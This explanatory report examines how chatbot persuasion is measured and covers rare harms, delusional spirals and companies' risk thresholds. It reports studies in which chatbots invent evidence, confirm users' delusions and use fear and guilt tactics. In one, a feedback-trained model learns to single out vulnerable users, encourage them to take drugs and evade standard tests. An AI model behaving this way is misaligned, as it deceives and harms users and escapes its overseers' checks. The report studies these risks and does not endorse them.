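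The share of participants who changed their minds needs to be compared with the same share in a control group. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* describes a study in which 29% of participants reversed their position, from an inaccurate belief to a more accurate one, after talking with ChatGPT. That 29% includes anyone who would have given a different answer the second time without the conversation.

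### How many people could have changed sides

We can't observe the chatbot's effect on each person, but the two groups' results limit what those effects can be. In the earlier example about units, 42% of the chatbot group ended up above 50, compared with 37% of the control group. The share of people the chatbot won over, minus the share it drove away, must therefore be 5 percentage points. At one extreme, it won over 5% and drove nobody away. At the other, it won over all of the 42% who ended up above 50 and drove away all of the 37% who would have been above 50 without the persuasive conversation.

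First ratings narrow this range a lot. Suppose that 37 of every 100 people start above 50, and that these are the results:

| Starting position | Above 50 after a neutral chat | Above 50 after the persuasive chat |
|---|---|---|
| 37 supporters | 35 | 35 |
| 63 opponents | 2 | 7 |

Only two supporters would have ended at or below 50 after a neutral chat, so the chatbot kept at most two on its side. Only seven opponents ended above 50, so it won over at most seven. In total, it kept or won over between 5 and 9 people per 100, and it drove away no more than 4.

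A similar limit applies to how much individual effects vary. Their SD must lie between the difference and the sum of the two groups' SDs. In the US election experiment, second ratings had an SD of about 10.5 points after adjusting for first ratings. If that was true of both groups, individual effects could have had an SD of anything from 0 to about 21 points. All three patterns in the first table fit within this range. The upper end is implausible, because the people who would have ended up highest after one chatbot would have to end up lowest after the other. But the limits alone don't exclude it, so researchers need other evidence to narrow the range.

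### Comparing how widely ratings vary

The spread of ratings gives some evidence of whether everyone moved by the same amount or only some people moved. If everyone moves up 4 points, the standard deviation stays the same. If only some people move, ratings usually become more spread out.

Suppose that ratings have an SD of 30 without persuasion. Their variance, which is the square of the SD, is 900. Now one person in ten moves up 40 points. The variance of the individual effects is

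0.1 × 0.9 × 40² = 144

If the people who move have the same range of opinions as everyone else, the two variances add up to 1,044, a 16% increase that raises the SD from 30 to 32.3.

Researchers' chance of detecting the difference in variance depends on how many people took part. For normally distributed ratings and n people in each group, the logarithm of the ratio between the two variances has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 2 ÷ √n. A ratio of 1.16 has a logarithm of 0.148. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error is 0.063, so a study has about a 65% chance of finding a significant difference. With 250 in each group, the standard error doubles and the chance falls to about 20%. The third pattern, in which half the participants move away from the chatbot's position, is easier to detect because it raises the variance by 400, or 44%. A study with 250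 people per group would detect it more than 80% of the time.

Adjusting for first ratings helps here too. If they account for half of the original variance of 900, 450 remains, and the extra 144 increases it by 32%. A study with 250 people per group then has nearly a 60% chance of detecting the increase caused by the one in ten.

Comparing the spread of the two groups can still miss large individual effects. If the conversation moves only some participants, raising each by 40 points, and they would otherwise have averaged 20 points below everyone else, they end up averaging 20 points above the rest and the spread doesn't change. Persuasion may well work like this, since chatbots tend to move initial opponents more than supporters. Finding the same spread in both groups therefore doesn't show that everyone moved equally far. A wider spread doesn't prove that people moved by different amounts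 either, because a long conversation might just make some participants answer more carelessly.

Repeated conversations can also reveal differences between individuals. In the 2026 project with debaters and canvassers, each debater held about 18 conversations in the first study, so Hackenburg and colleagues could estimate how persuasive individual humans were. None of their 318 estimates exceeded the average for AI, which suggests that the low human averages don't hide a few exceptionally persuasive people. The people on the other side of these conversations had about four each. Someone unusually easy to persuade should change her views a lot in most of her conversations, whatever the policy. Four conversations are too few to identify such a person reliably, but data from all 4,055 people could show whether a persuadable minority exists.

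### Which groups move more

Most research on how effects vary compares groups that researchers can identify beforehand, such as men and women or Democrats and Republicans. Assignment is random within each group, so each group's average effect is as trustworthy as the overall average, though less precise.

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck used their 59 experiments on political advertisements to test whether small average effects come from large effects that cancel out. The effects were similarly small for attack and positive advertisements, in battleground and other states, and among supporters of different parties. This is good evidence that advertisements don't strongly attract one party's voters while repelling the other's, but weaker evidence about susceptible individuals, who might be spread evenly across parties and states.

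Hackenburg and colleagues planned 14 subgroup comparisons in advance, covering 49 demographic, political and psychological groups. AI's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of the groups, where it ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points. The lead clearly varied with only two characteristics. It was 8.7 points among people whose first ratings were fairly low and 3.7 among those whose first ratings were fairly high, who also had less room to move. It was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the policy and 5.4 among those who knew more.

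These figures measure AI's lead over humans, so they don't show that AI moved every group equally. If AI moved one group by 20 points and another by 8, and humans moved them by 14 and 2, AI's lead would be 6 points in both groups.

Costello and colleagues tested more directly whether the effect varied between people. They pooled their four experiments, with 3,996 participants, and used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches many characteristics at once for those that predict larger or smaller effects. They measured the effect as the gap between people whose chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory and people whose chatbot argued against it. The gap was 17.5 points in the quarter of participants predicted to be least affected and 39.1 points in the quarter predicted to be most affected.

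People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, while frequent users of AI moved less. More educated people were slightly more resistant. Political identity, age, race and religiosity were not reliably associated with how far people moved, as in the advertising results. A researcher who compared only Republicans with Democrats would have concluded that the effect was uniform, even though it varied a good deal with trust in AI.

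The gap also varied by topic. It was 38.7 points for the theory that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job and 18.3 for the theory of a cover-up at Area 51, a secret military base associated with stories about aliens.

Even the quarter of people who were hardest to persuade moved substantially, so these results don't fit the extreme pattern in which a few people account for the whole average. If the two chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved that quarter by about 9 points and the easiest quarter by about 20. But each quarter's figure is also an average, and the method can't identify differences between people who look alike on every characteristic the researchers measured.

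Which group changes most can also depend on the outcome measured. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their chatbots mainly changed the attitudes of people who didn't support a petition, but mainly affected whether its supporters signed it. A person whose rating barely changed may therefore have been strongly affected in another way.

### Opponents who end up in support

In the 2026 British project, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with AI. Some of them would have crossed the midpoint without any persuasion. For example, a person who first answers 45 may answer 52 after discussing recycling for 15 minutes. The AI's effect on conversions is therefore 48% minus the share of initial opponents in the control group who ended up in support.

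The results for human persuaders limit how large that share can be. Between 24% and 34% of initial opponents ended up in support after talking with a human, depending on the type of persuader. Even the least successful type presumably converted at least as large a share as a chat about a non-political topic would have. If so, the control group's share was at most about 24%, and the AI's effect was between 24 and 48 percentage points. If the control group's share was 10%, for example, the effect would be 38 points.

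An effect of at least 24 points means that the AI changed the stated position of roughly a quarter or more of the opponents it talked with, which is hard to call small. Some of them may have moved only from 49 to 51, so this doesn't show that a quarter changed their minds deeply. The effect on attitudes had also faded considerably by a follow-up months later.

### Large changes in beliefs about conspiracies

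Researchers have to report the whole distribution of changes to show how often people's beliefs change by a large amount. Costello and colleagues did this for their first experiment, which had 1,092 participants. Each person described a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about, rated how likely it was to be true, and talked with a version of GPT-4o, with its safeguards removed, that argued for or against it.

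On average, the two chatbots were about equally effective. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. But belief fell by at least 40 points in 16% of the people whose chatbot argued against the theory, while it rose by that much in only 7% of those whose chatbot argued for it. Promoting the theory more often led to small changes. It seems to have convinced many people that there might be something in the theory, while debunking convinced fewer people but more of them completely.

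Participants had more room to fall than to rise on the scale, which explains part of the gap. First ratings averaged 55, with an SD of about 11 points. If they were normally distributed, about 91% of participants could have fallen by 40 points, but only about 67% could have risen that far. Among those with enough room, about 18% would have moved 40 points in the debunking condition and about 10% in the promotion condition.

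The researchers decided to examine the distribution only after seeing the data, which makes a chance finding more likely. But they found the same pattern in their later experiments, including one with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2.

None of the experiments had a control group without persuasion. Costello and colleagues explain that earlier control groups, who talked with an AI about something unrelated, hardly changed their beliefs on average. That is a reasonable basis for interpreting the averages but not the large individual changes, because equal numbers of people could have moved 40 points up and 40 points down by chance without changing the average. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's side, so the difference between 16% and 7% is good evidence that debunking produces large changes more often. But we can't tell how many of the 7% would have moved that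 much anyway.

A large change can also be short-lived. One participant thought the government might be spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and rated this belief at 49. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence for it, the rating rose to 99. The researchers then explained that the chatbot had misled the participant and provided a second conversation that corrected its false claims, after which the rating fell to 10. In the first experiment, such corrections lowered belief by 19.2 points on average, to below its starting level. People outside a study may never receive a correction.

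### Harms too rare for an experiment to find

A chatbot could have a moderate effect on nearly everyone and still severely harm a few people, for example by convincing them that they are being followed. Harm to so few people would hardly change the average effect. If a conversation moved one person in 1,000 by 80 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average would be 0.08 points.

Counting severe cases directly doesn't help much if they are rare. Suppose that none of 3,000 participants suffers serious harm. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no cases would be

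(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or 5%. A rate of 1 in 1,000 is therefore still just compatible with the result by the usual standard. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the highest plausible rate after seeing no cases among n people is about 3 ÷ n. To push the limit down to 1 in 100,000, researchers would need 300,000 participants without a single case.

Such rates matter for a product as widely used as ChatGPT, which has had more than 800 million weekly users. One in 1,000 of them would be more than 800,000 people.

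If some participants do suffer harm, researchers still have to compare the rate with that in a control group, because a few people in any large sample will develop delusions or become severely distressed even without talking to a chatbot. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 cases per 1,000, a study would need about 23,500 people in each group. Most of the experiments described here were much smaller, and few ethics committees would approve a study designed to find out how often a chatbot causes psychosis.

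Persuasion experiments may also miss the people and situations where severe harm is most likely. Participants are well enough to complete a survey, they talk to a chatbot for a few minutes, and researchers tell them afterwards what it was doing. To study rare cases, researchers therefore have to look at what happens when people use chatbots in ordinary life.

### Severe cases in ordinary use

The largest such analysis is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The team used another copy of Claude to rate 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. One rating measured "reality distortion potential", which was severe if the chatbot confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information. The team also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such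 as a user acting on a false belief.

| What the conversation contained | Share of conversations | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| A user in an extremely vulnerable state | About 0.3% | 300 |
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs that the user's view of reality was distorted | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs that the user acted against their own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |

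Severe dependence, where people say they can't get through the day without the chatbot, appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations but was rarer than severe vulnerability. The risk also varied a lot by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the problems studied, compared with below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use.

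These rates are shares of conversations, and converting them to shares of people requires knowing how the affected conversations are distributed across users. Suppose a typical user has 200 conversations a year. If severe distortion potential were equally likely in each of them, about 14% of users would encounter it at least once a year. If the same number of affected conversations came from a small group who had 50 each a year, only 0.3% of users would be affected. The published rates fit both possibilities.

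The ratings may also contain errors. In more than 95% of test cases, Claude's rating was within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. But only 0.076% of conversations were rated severe, so if Claude wrongly gave that rating to 3 in every 10,000 harmless conversations, these mistakes would make up about 40% of the severe ratings. Sharma and colleagues think that their estimates of actual distortion are probably too low, though, because someone who acts on bad advice may never return to say so.

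The figures also don't show that the chatbot caused the distorted beliefs. Many users already had a suspicion and asked the chatbot to confirm it. In some conversations, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that a user was under surveillance. This may have made the delusion worse, or the user may have been just as convinced without it. To find out, researchers would need to know what happened to similar people who didn't use a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues are also careful about the rise in such conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, because they found it in conversations that users had chosen to rate, and the kind of people who submit ratings may have changed.

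In these conversations, the chatbot mostly distorted people's views by agreeing with them (sycophancy). A persuasion experiment that measures how far a chatbot moves people toward an opposing position will not detect this. Experiments on whether chatbots can strengthen people's existing views found no average effect on confidence, but a few vulnerable users could become far more certain without visibly changing that average.

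Reports of individual cases describe what can happen to those users. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites almost 300 cases, documented by the Human Line Project, in which long interactions with a chatbot led people to high confidence in outlandish beliefs. It also cites reports that link serious cases to at least 14 deaths. Among 800 million users, 300 cases would be fewer than one in two million, but these counts can't establish a rate because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. The paper itself presents a mathematical model in which a sycophantic chatbot can lead even a perfectly rational user into a false belief. The model shows that the process doesn't depend on gullibility in principle, but it can't show how often this happens.

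The transcripts in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) come from 19 people who had been through a delusional spiral. Nine developed pseudoscientific theories, such as ways to travel faster than light, nine discussed whether the AI was sentient, and three felt that someone was watching them. Because the study included only people who had been through a spiral, it can't be used to estimate how common spirals are.

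The transcripts do show that these users' exposure was very different from that of experimental participants. The 19 people exchanged about 391,000 messages with chatbots in 4,761 conversations, an average of about 20,000 messages and 250 conversations each. An experiment with a single short conversation resembles at most one of those 250. The median conversation had 14 messages, about as many as in a typical persuasion experiment, but the mean was 82, so some must have been extremely long.

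### Chatbots that manipulate only a few users

In the cases so far, similar chatbot behaviour affects people differently. A chatbot could also behave differently toward the people it can influence most easily.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how this could happen in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Companies can train a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers imitated this process with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, and simulated users, whose ratings came from another language model. In one scenario, users told the chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Some users, whom the researchers called "gameable", gave the chatbot a thumbs-up if it encouraged them, while the others preferred responsible advice.

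After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model to produce more of what had earned a thumbs-up and less of what had earned a thumbs-down. When all the users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour within a few rounds. When only 2% were gameable, it learned to recognize them from what they said about themselves. It encouraged these users to take drugs and gave everyone else appropriate advice. In the main version, the gameable users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target them without such obvious clues.

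An average can easily hide this kind of behaviour. If the chatbot moved the 2% of users who are gameable by 40 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average effect would be 0.8 points. A tester who tried it with 100 randomly chosen users would meet about two gameable ones, and would have a 13% chance of meeting none. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also failed to distinguish the model trained with 2% gameable users from the original.

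The obvious remedies worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety training, even as much as three quarters of the data, did little to stop the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some scenarios, but in a ticket-booking scenario the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began discouraging users from booking at all, which is harder to notice.

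The experiment shows that training on user ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't show that any company's chatbot behaves this way. The researchers decided which simulated users would reward harmful advice and trained the model on little else. Real users' ratings are less consistent, and a company might notice complaints from users or their families. Williams and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with larger models (up to 27 billion parameters) and again found harmful behaviour, but these were still far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

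Later data from real users support one of the experiment's main assumptions. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with at least a moderate potential to distort people's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. They also tested a model that companies could use to score answers during training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave the higher score to the answer with the greater potential for distortion. A company that trained a chatbot on such ratings or scores could therefore reward harmful answers without intending to. It is still unknown whether a chatbot trained on real ratings would learn to single out the users who give those ratings.

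Testers could check whether a chatbot exploits vulnerable users by giving it the same question from many simulated users who differ only in how vulnerable they seem, and comparing its answers. Williams and colleagues found that which users testers simulate matters, because a model may exploit only people who resemble those it learned to exploit in training. The company that trained the model can check its answers to such people directly, but outside testers usually don't have access to the training conversations.

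## Whether risk assessments should rely on average effects

AI companies test new models for dangerous abilities, and the results can lead them to add safeguards or delay a release. In cybersecurity, for example, they check whether a model can break into a well-protected system. Persuasion is harder to test this way, because even a harmless model changes some people's minds. A company has to decide how much persuasion is too much, and an average effect in scale points is an obvious measure. None of the main policies in late 2026 sets a public limit on that average.

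### What current policies require

In an early version of its safety rules, OpenAI graded its models' persuasiveness from "low" to "critical", as it did their ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) no longer includes persuasion. The company now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

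OpenAI decided that persuasion doesn't meet these criteria. It restricts the use of its products in political campaigns and investigates misuse, such as covert influence operations. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company was preparing another version of its framework. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing version to a new model.

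The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion did not even become a "research category", OpenAI's label for risks that need more study before it can track them. A safety researcher who defended the decision to Fortune (2025) argued that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than risks such as help with a biological weapon. This argument is only partly convincing, because experiments can measure before release how far a model moves people's opinions. But they can't yet measure how much severe harm would follow, and OpenAI's criteria require tests that track the harm.

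OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, does list "harmful manipulation", including election interference, as a systemic risk. OpenAI wrote it partly to follow the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act. The framework describes three levels of dangerous capability for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control over AI, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests beforehand. The Code doesn't set an effect size for persuasion either.

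The two OpenAI documents also define severe harm differently. The newer one includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Suppose a chatbot persuades 400,000 people to refuse a vaccine, and refusing raises each person's risk of death by 1 in 1,000. About 400 people would die, which is more than 50 but far short of the thousands in the older document. It is unclear whether 400,000 separate conversations would count as a single incident.

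Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to a threshold for persuasion. A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and severe harm would probably increase compared with a world without generative AI. The company also sets lower "alert thresholds", which prompt a closer assessment and usually new safeguards. It gives no number for "substantially" and describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory.

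Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the company applied an earlier version of this policy. In a study with 610 British participants, some talked with a chatbot instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use. Others read flash cards with common arguments on the same topic. The researchers compared how many people in each group changed their beliefs, signed a petition or agreed to donate. Gemini 3 Pro had a larger effect than the cards on most measures, but did not differ significantly from its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind concluded that the results did not come near the alert thresholds, but did not give the thresholds' values.

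The company reports these effects as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the share of people who experience it divided by the share who don't:

odds ratio = odds after talking with the chatbot ÷ odds after reading the cards

An odds ratio of 2 could mean that the share of people who donate rises from 5% to 9.5%, or from 50% to 67%. The second increase is nearly four times as large in percentage points. A threshold for the odds ratio would therefore allow very different numbers of persuaded people, depending on how many would have donated anyway.

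The study was also too small to detect moderate differences between models. Even if 421 people had talked with each model, as many as in the report's whole chatbot condition, the difference between two shares near 50% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro could therefore be noticeably more persuasive than its predecessor without producing a statistically significant result.

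British and international bodies mainly supply evidence. The UK AI Security Institute is not a regulator, so its results don't oblige a company to act. Its 2025 project with Hackenburg and colleagues measured average effects and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims made by chatbots. Experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio write the International AI Safety Report for governments. The report reviews existing research and doesn't set thresholds.

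| Organization or policy | What it measures | Effect size that triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Nothing on persuasion | None |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Mainly misuse after release | None |
| Google DeepMind | Changed beliefs and actions, use of manipulative tactics | An alert threshold without a published value |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies choose their own tests | None |
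| UK AI Security Institute | Average effects and accuracy | None |
| International AI Safety Report | No measurements of its own | None |

### The case for average effects

Evaluators could instead ask people how persuasive a text seems. Chen and colleagues (2025) criticize OpenAI for relying mainly on such ratings when it classified its o1 model as a "medium" persuasion risk. Earlier research found that the messages people rate as persuasive are rarely the ones that change the most minds. A reader may give a high rating to an argument she already agreed with, or a low one to an argument that annoys her but that she keeps thinking about.

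Linch gives an example of how much the two measures can differ. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The model's arguments ranked at about the 78th percentile of human ones. When other researchers secretly let GPT-4o post on the forum, it ranked at the 98th percentile for changing people's minds. On a normal curve, the gap is about 1.3 standard deviations. But the chatbots on the forum also invented personal histories, so the different measures may explain only part of the gap.

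Asking people for their opinions before and after a message is better, but the experiment still has to be well designed. Chen and colleagues credit Anthropic with measuring actual changes of opinion in a 2024 test. They also note that people who read the human-written arguments were much more likely to have taken part more than once, which could bias the comparison with AI. Average effects from a randomized experiment avoid this problem.

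Average effects can also show whether a safeguard works. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell users when they are talking with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this on 1,500 British adults, who talked with a campaign's chatbot about one of 60 policies. The researchers chose policies on which chatbots had been relatively persuasive before. The chatbot was the same for everyone, but the information about it varied:

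| What participants saw | Average change in rating |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 scale points |
| A label identifying the AI | 13.1 scale points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 scale points |

The AI label made almost no difference, and the experiment ruled out a reduction of more than 3.7 points, even though nearly 98% of the people who saw the label remembered it. If the experiment had only tested whether people noticed the label, the label would have seemed very effective. Almost everyone knew they were talking with an AI even without the label, so they learned little from it. Revealing the chatbot's purpose, by contrast, cut the change in half.

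The three figures may include some drift, because there was no neutral control group, but this doesn't affect the differences between them.

Average effects also allow comparisons between models, provided that the test includes more than one set of instructions. The first of the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues shows why. The effects below combine the results for immigration and the minimum wage, in percentage points:

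| Model | Simple instruction | Instruction to use information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |

GPT-4.1 ranks second in persuasiveness with the simple instruction and last with the information strategy. A company that tested only the information strategy would have underestimated the model's effect by about a quarter. Someone who wanted to misuse the model could try both and keep the better one, so the higher figure is more relevant to a risk assessment.

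### Objections and replies

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla argue that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk, because people outside a study can avoid openly persuasive chatbots. This is mainly a reason to keep the average effect but multiply it by a realistic estimate of the share of people who would use such chatbots.

The effect also depends on the model's instructions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares ordinary informational conversations with ones in which the model has instructions to argue for a side. The ordinary conversations had no detectable effect on people's positions, and the researchers could rule out effects as large as the smallest they had decided in advance would matter. With explicit instructions, the effect was large. An average from a persuasion experiment is therefore of little use for estimating the effect of a normal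 assistant, but it is the right kind of figure for judging what a campaign could do with the same model.

Linch raises the opposite worry, that experiments may understate how persuasive a determined person could make a model. On Reddit, accounts run with GPT-4o posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Researchers who follow ethical rules can't normally test such methods, but a fraudster or a foreign government can use them. A real campaign could also spend months improving its chatbot and combine the conversations with fake accounts or personal data.

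Assessors can narrow this gap by testing the strongest instructions and extra training they can find and treating the result as a minimum, as OpenAI does when it tests models for other dangerous capabilities. The effect of unrestricted lying still remains uncertain. Linch places today's models between an average person and an average professional in persuasiveness, lower than the experiments alone suggest, because their visible impact on the world seems small. However, successful covert persuasion would be hard to see, so the visible impact may understate how persuasive the models are.

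Average effects are least useful where a few people suffer most of the harm, because an ordinary persuasion experiment is usually too small to detect harm that is concentrated in so few people. Defenders of average effects can reply that no single safety test covers every risk, and that companies can look for rare cases by monitoring real conversations. This is a good reason to run the experiments, but it doesn't justify treating a low average as evidence that a model is safe for vulnerable users.

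An average effect also doesn't distinguish honest argument from manipulation, since either could move a rating by 10 points. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) contrasts an AI that gives someone facts to help them make a sound medical decision with an AI that frightens them into a harmful one.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues tested how much this matters with Gemini 3 Pro in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). Their nine studies had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Some talked with a chatbot that had a hidden goal and was told to use tactics such as fear, guilt and false urgency. Others talked with one that had the same goal but was told not to deceive them. The rest read flash cards that favoured one side.

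On public policy, 30.3% of messages from the chatbot instructed to manipulate contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% of the other chatbot's. Both were more effective than the cards on three of the four measures, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two chatbots, so someone who looked only at the effects could not have identified the one instructed to manipulate. The tactics did help in some other tests, for example by making people more likely to strengthen an existing belief about an investment and to switch their preference between two food supplements.

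Average effects don't measure honesty, so researchers can measure tactics and accuracy separately. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to find manipulative passages and checked its judgements against several thousand human ones. They did this check only for public policy, so the method may not work as well for financial or medical advice. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that training and instructions that made chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A rising average effect can therefore be a reason to check a model's honesty.

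Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment suggests another approach, which is to measure how much of an effect depends on concealment. About half the change in opinion disappeared when people knew the chatbot's purpose and instructions, so that half seems to have depended on hiding them. But it would be wrong to call all of that half manipulation, because people who know they are talking with an advocate may also discount true arguments.

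A company must still decide whether failed attempts to manipulate count. Google DeepMind bases its threshold on outcomes. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the company saw no sign that this changed more minds, and it judged Gemini 3 Pro below the threshold. That is consistent with a policy about severe harm, but a user may object to a chatbot that tries to frighten her even if it fails.

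### Which measures suit which risks

The following table shows which quantities matter for four different risks, and how far the research described here has measured them:

| Quantity | Election influence | Fraud | Harm to vulnerable users | Slant in a widely used assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect | Needed. Measured for opinions and stated votes | Needed as average money lost. Only small-stakes tests | Of little use | Needed. Measured in a few studies |
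| Take-up | Needed. Measured in a few campaigns | Needed. Not measured | Needed as hours of use. Measured for a few severe cases | Needed. Rough estimates |
| Persistence | Needed until election day. Measured for up to ten months | Needed only until the victim pays | Needed. Not measured | Needed. Measured only for single conversations |
| Share with large shifts | Less important than the net share who switch | Needed as the share who lose large sums. Not measured | Needed. Rates per conversation, but no causal estimate | Needed only if some groups react strongly |
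| Accuracy | Needed to judge whether voters are misled. Measured | Of little use, since the offer is false anyway | Needed. Estimated from real conversations | Needed. Measured mainly for chatbots told to persuade |
| Cost | Needed. Estimated | Needed. Not measured | Not needed | Of little use, since users come on their own |

Researchers have measured most of these quantities for elections, but in different studies. A forecaster has to combine an average from one country with take-up from another, and assume that the people who reply to a campaign resemble paid participants. An average measured in one country also may not hold in another. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between India and the two Western countries in 22 of 24 comparisons.

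Fraud requires a different calculation, because a few victims can make it profitable:

profit = people contacted × take-up × share who pay × average payment − costs

Suppose a fraudster's chatbot contacts 100,000 people, and 1% reply. Of these 1,000 people, 10 believe the chatbot completely and lose $2,000 each. The fraudster receives $20,000, and the 1,000 conversations might cost about $50 at the 5 cents each that Chen and colleagues assumed. If trust in the offer rises by 100 scale points among the victims and not at all among the other 990 who replied, the average effect is 1 point. This serious crime would therefore have a smaller average effect than a chatbot arguing for Harris or Trump.

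The closest evidence comes from the investment task in Akbulut and colleagues' studies. Participants divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in their own currency, between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a small real bonus on their choice. People who had talked with either chatbot were more likely to stake the bonus than those who had read the cards. This shows that a chatbot can affect a small financial decision. However, the participants trusted the study's investment platform and could lose no more than about a pound or a dollar. A victim of fraud may have to send her savings to a stranger, and she has time to ask a relative or her bank first.

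Companies have vulnerable users' conversations but usually lack a comparison group of similar people who don't use a chatbot. They could instead randomly give some users a safeguard, such as a version of the chatbot that agrees less readily with strange beliefs, and compare how often the warning signs appear with and without it.

Tests for slant in an assistant should use ordinary conditions. A company could have people ask its normal assistant about a policy, without instructing it to persuade, and measure whether their views move in one direction. The average should count shifts in opposite directions as positive and negative, so that movements toward the middle from both sides cancel out.

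### Absolute and relative thresholds

An absolute threshold limits how far a model may move people compared with no persuasion. A relative one limits how much more persuasive it may be than something that already exists, such as a human canvasser or an advertisement. The table applies one hypothetical threshold of each kind to results from earlier experiments, in scale points:

| AI result | Human comparison | AI effect is at least 5 points | AI is at least 1.5 times as effective |
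|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on immigration: 9 | Three-minute video: 9 | Yes | No |
| Chatbot for Harris or Trump: 1.5 | Presidential advertisement, 2020: 0.8 | No | Yes |
| Leading models on UK policies: 12.9 | Elite debaters: 8.3 | Yes | Yes |
| The same models: 12.9 | Debaters coached with AI: 9.7 | Yes | No |

The immigration chatbot exceeds only the absolute threshold, and the election chatbot only the relative one. The last two rows use the same AI result and differ only in whom the researchers compared it with. The models were 2.7 times as effective as ordinary members of the public, who moved people 4.7 points. In Chen and colleagues' minimum-wage comparison, a statistical adjustment raised the ratio from 1.4 to 2.3, moving it above the relative threshold.

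Relative thresholds have the advantage of measuring what AI adds to existing persuasion. OpenAI follows this reasoning in requiring that a risk be new, as does Google DeepMind in using a world without generative AI as its baseline.

An AI that is only as persuasive as a human can still bring a large change if it is much cheaper. A company could run a million AI conversations at once if enough people took part, but a campaign can't hire a million skilled canvassers for a week. A threshold that compares AI with human persuaders should therefore also compare their cost and reach. The human baseline also has to stay fixed. Debaters became more persuasive after practising with an AI coach, which made the AI's lead look smaller even though voters faced more persuasion from both.

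Comparing each model only with its predecessor is especially risky. Suppose each of four new versions raises the share of people who change their minds by 5 percentage points. In a study with a margin of error of 7 points, each version could pass as "not significantly different" from the last, even though the total increase is 20 points. Google DeepMind also compares its models with flash cards, which should reveal such a rise if the cards stay the same.

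Whether a relative or an absolute threshold is better depends on the risk. For elections, a relative threshold makes sense because campaigns already try to persuade voters, so the concern is how AI changes the contest. For fraud or delusions, an absolute limit on harm is more appropriate, because a person who loses her savings to a chatbot is no better off if a human swindler could have taken them.
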